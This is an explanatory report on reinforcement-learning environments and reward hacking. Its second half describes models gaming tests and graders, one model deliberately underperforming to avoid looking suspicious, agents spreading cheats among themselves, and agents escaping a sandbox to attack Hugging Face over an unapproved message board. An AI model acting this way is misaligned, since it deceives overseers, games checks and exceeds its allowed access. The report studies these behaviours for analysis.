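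Websites take more work because someone has to build a copy. Kourabi and Patel reported that vendors hired developers overseas to imitate sites such as DoorDash, and that a copy often cost about $20,000. OpenAI had bought hundreds, which at that price comes to several million dollars, and a lab can reuse them for later models. More than 35 companies were selling environments, most with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Anthropic was buying from more than a dozen, probably hoping competition would lower prices. Patel and Kourabi had predicted these start-ups in June, and they had appeared within seven months.

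Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI labs for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, so their account is partly independent of SemiAnalysis's. Tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, and buyers who wanted exclusive use paid four or five times as much. They repeated SemiAnalysis's price for simple websites, but one interviewee put a good copy of a complex product like Slack at around $300,000. They also cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At the usual prices, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks.

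These sums are still small next to the cost of chips. Barber and Denain give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. Their interviewees described quality control as the main limit. They said experts were fairly easy to find, but it was hard to manage them, check their work and make sure they weren't having a language model do it. One founder said the company could earn more if it could produce more tasks at the required quality. A lab researcher complained of "a large amount of useless bad environments", many of them buggy copies of websites. Bad tasks also waste compute. Mechanize, which sells environments and so has an interest in the question, estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on compute for each task in training, 12 times the price of a $200 task.

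Buyers also want tasks that are hard but not impossible. Several interviewees asked for a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. A rate of 2% sounds useless, but the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{64} \approx 0.73$$

The chance of at least one success is 92% with 128 attempts and 15% with only 8. One success in 64 is enough for GRPO, because the successful attempt gets an advantage of about +7.9 while each failure gets about −0.13. On tasks this hard, all 64 attempts fail about 27% of the time and are wasted.

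Hard tasks also make grading errors more damaging. If a grader wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts and the model succeeds half the time, only about 1% of rewarded attempts are wrong. If the model succeeds 2% of the time, about a third are wrong. This helps explain why buyers cared so much about quality.

### Would better environments cause a jump?

In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (September 2025), Ryan Greenblatt disputed the idea that better environments would suddenly speed up progress. The piece wasn't aimed at SemiAnalysis, and Greenblatt agreed that environments would matter a lot, enough to justify spending $1 billion on them. But Greenblatt argued that labs had already been improving their environments in 2024 and 2025, and that this was probably one of the causes of the existing trend. A steady trend consists of many advances that each look huge to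 the people working on them, and without new ones progress would slow down.

One counterargument is that labs had only just started to take quality seriously, so most of the gains were still to come. Greenblatt replied that the extra effort would be diverted from other projects that were nearly as useful. A second is that labs kept making mistakes in their largest training runs and would improve quickly once they stopped. Greenblatt thought that even a fourfold gain in effective compute would be worth only about half a year of progress. A third is that models would soon build good environments for themselves. Greenblatt expected their help to increase gradually, and guessed that they would need about three years to be able to make high-quality environments of a new kind mostly on their own.

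Greenblatt's argument is a good reason not to expect a jump by default. It is less convincing as a forecast, because the trend is only a few years old and the argument assumes labs can easily move effort to wherever it is most useful. The interviews suggest labs couldn't simply buy more good tasks, so a real advance in making or checking tasks could still matter more than Greenblatt expected.

### Environments built by models

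Models were already building many environments by the end of 2025. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek had its own model set up tens of thousands of coding environments from GitHub, and an automatic system created 1,827 more for general tool use. In March 2026, Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) described a pipeline that mined pull requests and planted bugs, the combination Kourabi and Patel had guessed at in January. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) compared four ways of turning existing tasks into new ones suited to a model's current ability. Each used 2.3 to 2.9 million tokens to produce 100 working environments. *SPADE* (2026) trains the model that designs the environments alongside the model that trains in them, so that the environments get harder as the second model improves.

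Getting an environment to run is now often the easier part of building one. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, an overview of these methods, describes one system in which more than 85% of environments worked on the first attempt. In another, a strong model tried each finished task 16 times, and about half the tasks were discarded because it never solved them. The overview also reports that adding environments helps a lot at first and then less and less. DeepSeek has automated some of the checking. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), several agents attempt each new task, and a separate agent searches their attempts for errors and ways to cheat.

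The largest public collection shows how uneven the results are. In July 2026 Prime Intellect released what it called more than 365,000 environments. Its *Scaling Agentic RL* explains that these are tasks from 23 existing collections, which the company adapted to work with one set of tools. About 137,600 are search questions, most of which come with a grader but no search tool. For several of the coding collections, Prime Intellect checked whether each task's tests passed with the known fix and, often, whether they failed without it.

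| Collection | Tasks before checking | Tasks kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 98% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |

The last of these comes from *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), which extended the original project to 20 programming languages without manual checking. Some of the loss came from languages where the installed software was broken throughout, so a few repairs might recover many tasks. The total of 365,000 still includes all 32,079.

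Prime Intellect also describes a fault that this check can't catch. Tests from a real pull request sometimes require the exact wording of an error message or the name of an internal function, so a model can fix the bug correctly and still fail. The known fix always passes because its author wrote the tests to match. In 2025, SWE-rebench used a classifier to detect the same fault, with 67% accuracy. In July 2026, Prime Intellect was still working on its own solution, which uses an agent as a judge.

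Copies of everyday apps are further behind. *Terrarium* (October 2026) still describes building environments at scale as challenging, because each app generally needs its own logic, starting data and graders. Its system looks up an app on the web, records an agent using the real app, and writes a specification. From that, it builds a working imitation and tasks to go with it.

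## Why did the report treat reward hacking as a practical obstacle, and is it still one?

In RL, a model learns whatever earns reward, even if the engineers wanted something else. Patel and Kourabi treated this reward hacking mainly as an engineering problem that slows labs down and makes their products worse.

### Why rewards are hard to get right

Writing a reward can take a lot of work even when the goal is clear. Patel and Kourabi's example was AlphaChip, a Google system that uses RL to arrange the parts of a chip. By their account it shortened the wiring of the TPUv6, one of Google's AI chips, by 6.2%. Its reward has roughly this form:

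$$R = -(\text{wire length} + \alpha \cdot \text{congestion} + \gamma \cdot \text{density})$$

Congestion is high where too many wires are packed into the same space, and density is high where too many parts are. Google's engineers set the weights $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ after many experiments, and decided that wire length mattered most. The weights affect which layouts the model learns to make. For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.5, a layout that saves 10 units of wire but adds 15 units of congestion raises the reward by 2.5, so the model learns to make more layouts like it. If $\alpha$ is 1, the same layout lowers the reward by 5.

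Rewards based on people's opinions are less predictable. Patel and Kourabi attributed GPT-4o's sycophancy, its tendency to flatter users and agree with them, partly to RL on user preferences. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so a model can score well by agreeing even when they are wrong.

In other cases the model exploits a specific flaw in the reward or the simulation. Patel and Kourabi cited an experiment by Popov and colleagues, who wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised that face by the height of a block without stacking it. In another case, a simulated robot being trained to walk found a software glitch that let it move without taking steps.

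Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did something similar with code. An outside evaluator found that it would edit the tests so that they all passed, without fixing the program. In the date bug example, the model could rewrite the test for 29 February to accept any answer, and training would then reinforce the trick. Engineers can lock the test file, but the model can still add a line to the program that returns the expected answer for that one date.

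Patel and Kourabi argued that designers usually learn of such flaws only after a model has exploited them. The problem is worse with language models because they have so many possible actions. A robot arm can only move its joints, but a model with a command line can do most of what a programmer can, so nobody can list all its possible actions in advance.

The evaluation group METR published good evidence for this in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), three days before the SemiAnalysis report. METR had tried its tasks on people and AI agents to make the tasks resistant to cheating, but OpenAI's o3 still found ways to cheat. One task was to write a fast program, and a grader compared the program's output with a correct answer. The program o3 wrote searched the running grader for that answer, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that it appeared almost instant. On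 another task, o3 redefined "equals" so that any comparison with its output came out true.

### How much did Claude 4 improve?

Patel and Kourabi wrote that Anthropic had "significantly reduced reward hacking" in Claude 4 through better environments, clearer rewards and monitoring. Anthropic reported results for three kinds of test in the Claude 4 system card, its safety report for the models. It later corrected some of these results, and the table uses the corrected figures.

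| Share of attempts with reward hacking | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems prone to hacking, judged by a classifier | 44% | 4% | 9% |
| The same problems, judged by hidden tests | 23% | 12% | 13% |
| Impossible tasks, no warning | 78% | 51% | 51% |
| Impossible tasks, with an instruction not to hack | 80% | 7% | 19% |
| Training environment 1 | 54% | 13% | 15% |
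| Training environment 2 | 4% | 2% | 2% |

The impossible tasks contained a deliberate fault, such as a test with the wrong answer. One task was to write a function that calculates integrals, but its test expected 0.152621 when the right answer was about 0.8427. Sonnet 3.7 wrote a special case that returned the wrong number, even when the user had asked it not to. Without that instruction, Opus 4 also made the function return the wrong number, but it told the user. When given the instruction, it left the function correct and reported the faulty test.

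The improvement was real, but its size depends on the measure. The classifier found a drop of about 80% to 90% on the coding problems, while the hidden tests found a drop of slightly less than half. Anthropic had also picked those problems because Sonnet 3.7 tended to game them, which makes any later model look better by comparison. Both new models still hacked half of the impossible tasks unless told not to.

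The figures available to Patel and Kourabi also made Opus 4 look better. The original card gave its hacking rate with the instruction as 5%, which Anthropic later raised to 19%. The caption still says the instruction reduced hacking in Opus 4 by a factor of more than nine, but on the corrected figures the factor is less than three. Sonnet 4, whose rate Anthropic revised from 10% to 7%, responded better to the instruction.

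An outside comparison, *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, supports the general claim. Across its scenarios, Opus 4 hacked less than Claude 3.7, and o3 hacked by far the most. But the older Claude 3.5 also hacked less than 3.7, so Claude 4 may look better partly because 3.7 was unusually bad. Hacking on impossible tasks has persisted. According to *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's later system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model hacked 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and 20% when told not to. Anthropic may have changed the test since Claude 4, so these figures don't give a reliable trend.

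### Did RL make o3 hallucinate?

Patel and Kourabi also blamed rewards for o3's tendency to make things up. RL usually rewards a correct final answer without checking the reasoning. A model could win a simple board game while reasoning from a mistaken version of the rules, and training would reinforce that mistake along with the winning moves. They thought this taught o3 to reason badly in new situations. They suggested having a reasoning model judge the whole chain of reasoning, or rewarding different parts of it separately.

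OpenAI confirmed in its o3 system card that o3 hallucinated more than o1 on PersonQA, a test of factual questions about people, and on SimpleQA, which covers a wider range of subjects.

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA, hallucinated | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA, correct | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA, hallucinated | 44% | 51% | 79% |

OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims overall, so it gets more right and more wrong, and said more research was needed to understand the cause. If these figures are shares of all the questions, o1 left 37% of PersonQA unanswered and o3 only 8%, and o3 answered 12 percentage points more of the questions correctly and 17 more incorrectly.

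This fits an explanation from Kalai and other OpenAI researchers, who argued in September 2025 that the usual grading method rewards guessing because a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know". GRPO would have the same effect in training. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times, guessing right twice, guessing wrong five times and admitting ignorance once. The admission gets the same negative advantage as the wrong guesses, so training discourages it just as much. If a wrong answer instead lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model had a better than even chance of being right.

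The two explanations are compatible, since both blame rewards based only on the final answer, but they call for different fixes. Better checks on reasoning would not stop a model from guessing if guessing were still rewarded. The o3 figures somewhat favour the guessing explanation, because they show that o3 answers more often. They can't confirm or rule out Patel and Kourabi's idea, because neither test scores the reasoning. Comparing two models also can't show that more RL was the cause.

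### A habit that may spread

Patel and Kourabi wrote that reward hacking was "of top importance to all of the labs". They expected solutions to draw on safety research, which would help companies sell AI to businesses. The commercial case for solving it is strong because customers don't want an agent that fakes its tests. The environment builders whom Barber and Denain interviewed for Epoch AI also ranked reward hacking first among their concerns. Safety researchers agree that it is a practical problem, but also worry that a model that learns to cheat at one task will behave worse elsewhere.

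METR's results give some reason for this. In tests of an early version of o3, METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, its general collection of software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times higher on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and o3 hacked in every run of one of them. METR suspected the rate was higher because o3 could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, though those tasks may also have been harder.

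o3 also seemed able to identify its behavior as cheating. METR asked it ten times whether one of its plans to hack a task matched the user's intention, and it answered no every time. METR then tried four additions to the instructions of another task, running each version 20 times. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference, and it still planned to hack in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt described research with real consequences. By contrast, METR knew of only one comparable hack by the people it had paid to attempt its tasks, although they earned more for higher scores.

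METR thought these hacks were fairly harmless because they were easy to spot. It was more worried about the obvious remedy, having a second model watch for cheating and take away reward when it finds some, because that would also reward any cheating the second model missed. METR preferred to use the second model to find flaws in the grader and then fix them.

A later case shows how a model could make its cheating harder to spot. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. The model submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

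The most direct evidence that the habit can spread comes from Anthropic. In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues studied misalignment that arose from reward hacking in the RL the company uses to train its products. Højmark and colleagues cite the study as evidence that training on overt hacks makes models behave worse on unrelated prompts, including deception and sabotage under some conditions. One partial remedy is "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that the hack is allowed, so that it does not learn to break rules to score. This reduced the spread, but Højmark and colleagues warn that it can still have unwanted effects.

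Højmark's team, from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, asked whether ordinary RL teaches a model to pursue the grader's approval. When the grader rewards good work, a model that wants approval acts just like one that wants to do the job, so the two motives are hard to tell apart. The researchers separated them by changing what the model believed about its grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents saying the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise.

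They did this with versions of o3 from two points in an RL run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did in the 87% case. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 also followed the grader's supposed preferences more often, though the size of the trend varied between tests. In a separate experiment, a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b trained to hack rewards shifted its behaviour by an average of 86 points to suit the grader,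 compared with 33 for the normal version.

The figures come from versions of o3 that OpenAI did not release, so they don't show how the finished product behaves. They still reveal a weakness in treating reward hacking purely as an engineering problem. Better graders can remove particular hacks, but they can't penalise a learned goal of getting approval if that goal produces the right behaviour throughout training. The goal becomes a problem later, when the model meets a flawed grader or its inputs suggest that nobody is checking.

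### Can companies engineer the problem away?

By the end of 2026 some companies had reduced visible cheating to low levels. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched that December by the security start-up Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It tests 20 models on the same 25 scenarios, which are kept private so that companies can't train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Gray Swan defines cheating broadly. In one example, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using.

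| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance, even though the individual figures are imprecise (the likely range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%). Training a capable agent therefore doesn't inevitably make it cheat often. Rates also differ between models from the same company, with Opus 5.5 cheating much less than Opus 5. This supports Patel and Kourabi's view that skilled engineering can reduce the problem.

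But Gray Swan tests finished models, so its results can't show what caused the difference. OpenAI may have repaired its graders, penalised cheating or trained its models to respect users' intentions. Its models may also be better at recognising a test. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.5 treated a choice between user and grader as a test and sided with the user. A model that optimises only for approval could score very well on Gray Swan's tracker.

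Any such test also depends on detecting the cheating. METR tried two detection methods on the same runs, and each missed hacks that the other found. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known loopholes in tasks so that a program can reliably record when a model uses one. This makes the count more accurate, but only for the planted loopholes.

Cheating rates also vary with the task. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks. All five sometimes cheated, which meant leaving the permitted area or breaking an explicit rule. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI regards its figures as minimums because its monitor may have missed some cases. These models are older than the best performers on Gray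 Swan's list, so the higher rates may reflect older training, more tempting tasks or both.

Instructions not to cheat help more than they did with o3, but they don't fully solve the problem. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three levels of warning against cheating. The strictest warning reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when warned. Some cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's own systems. Without a warning, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly, so a lab that relied on the raw scores would badly overestimate its models.

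A model that rarely cheats alone may still cheat in a group, so a low cheating score for single agents, such as Gray Swan's, is weak evidence of how a team of them will behave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of agents cheated. Most also copied a cheat labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

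AI agents cheating together have already done damage outside a test. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board while looking for ways to fool the automatic grader.
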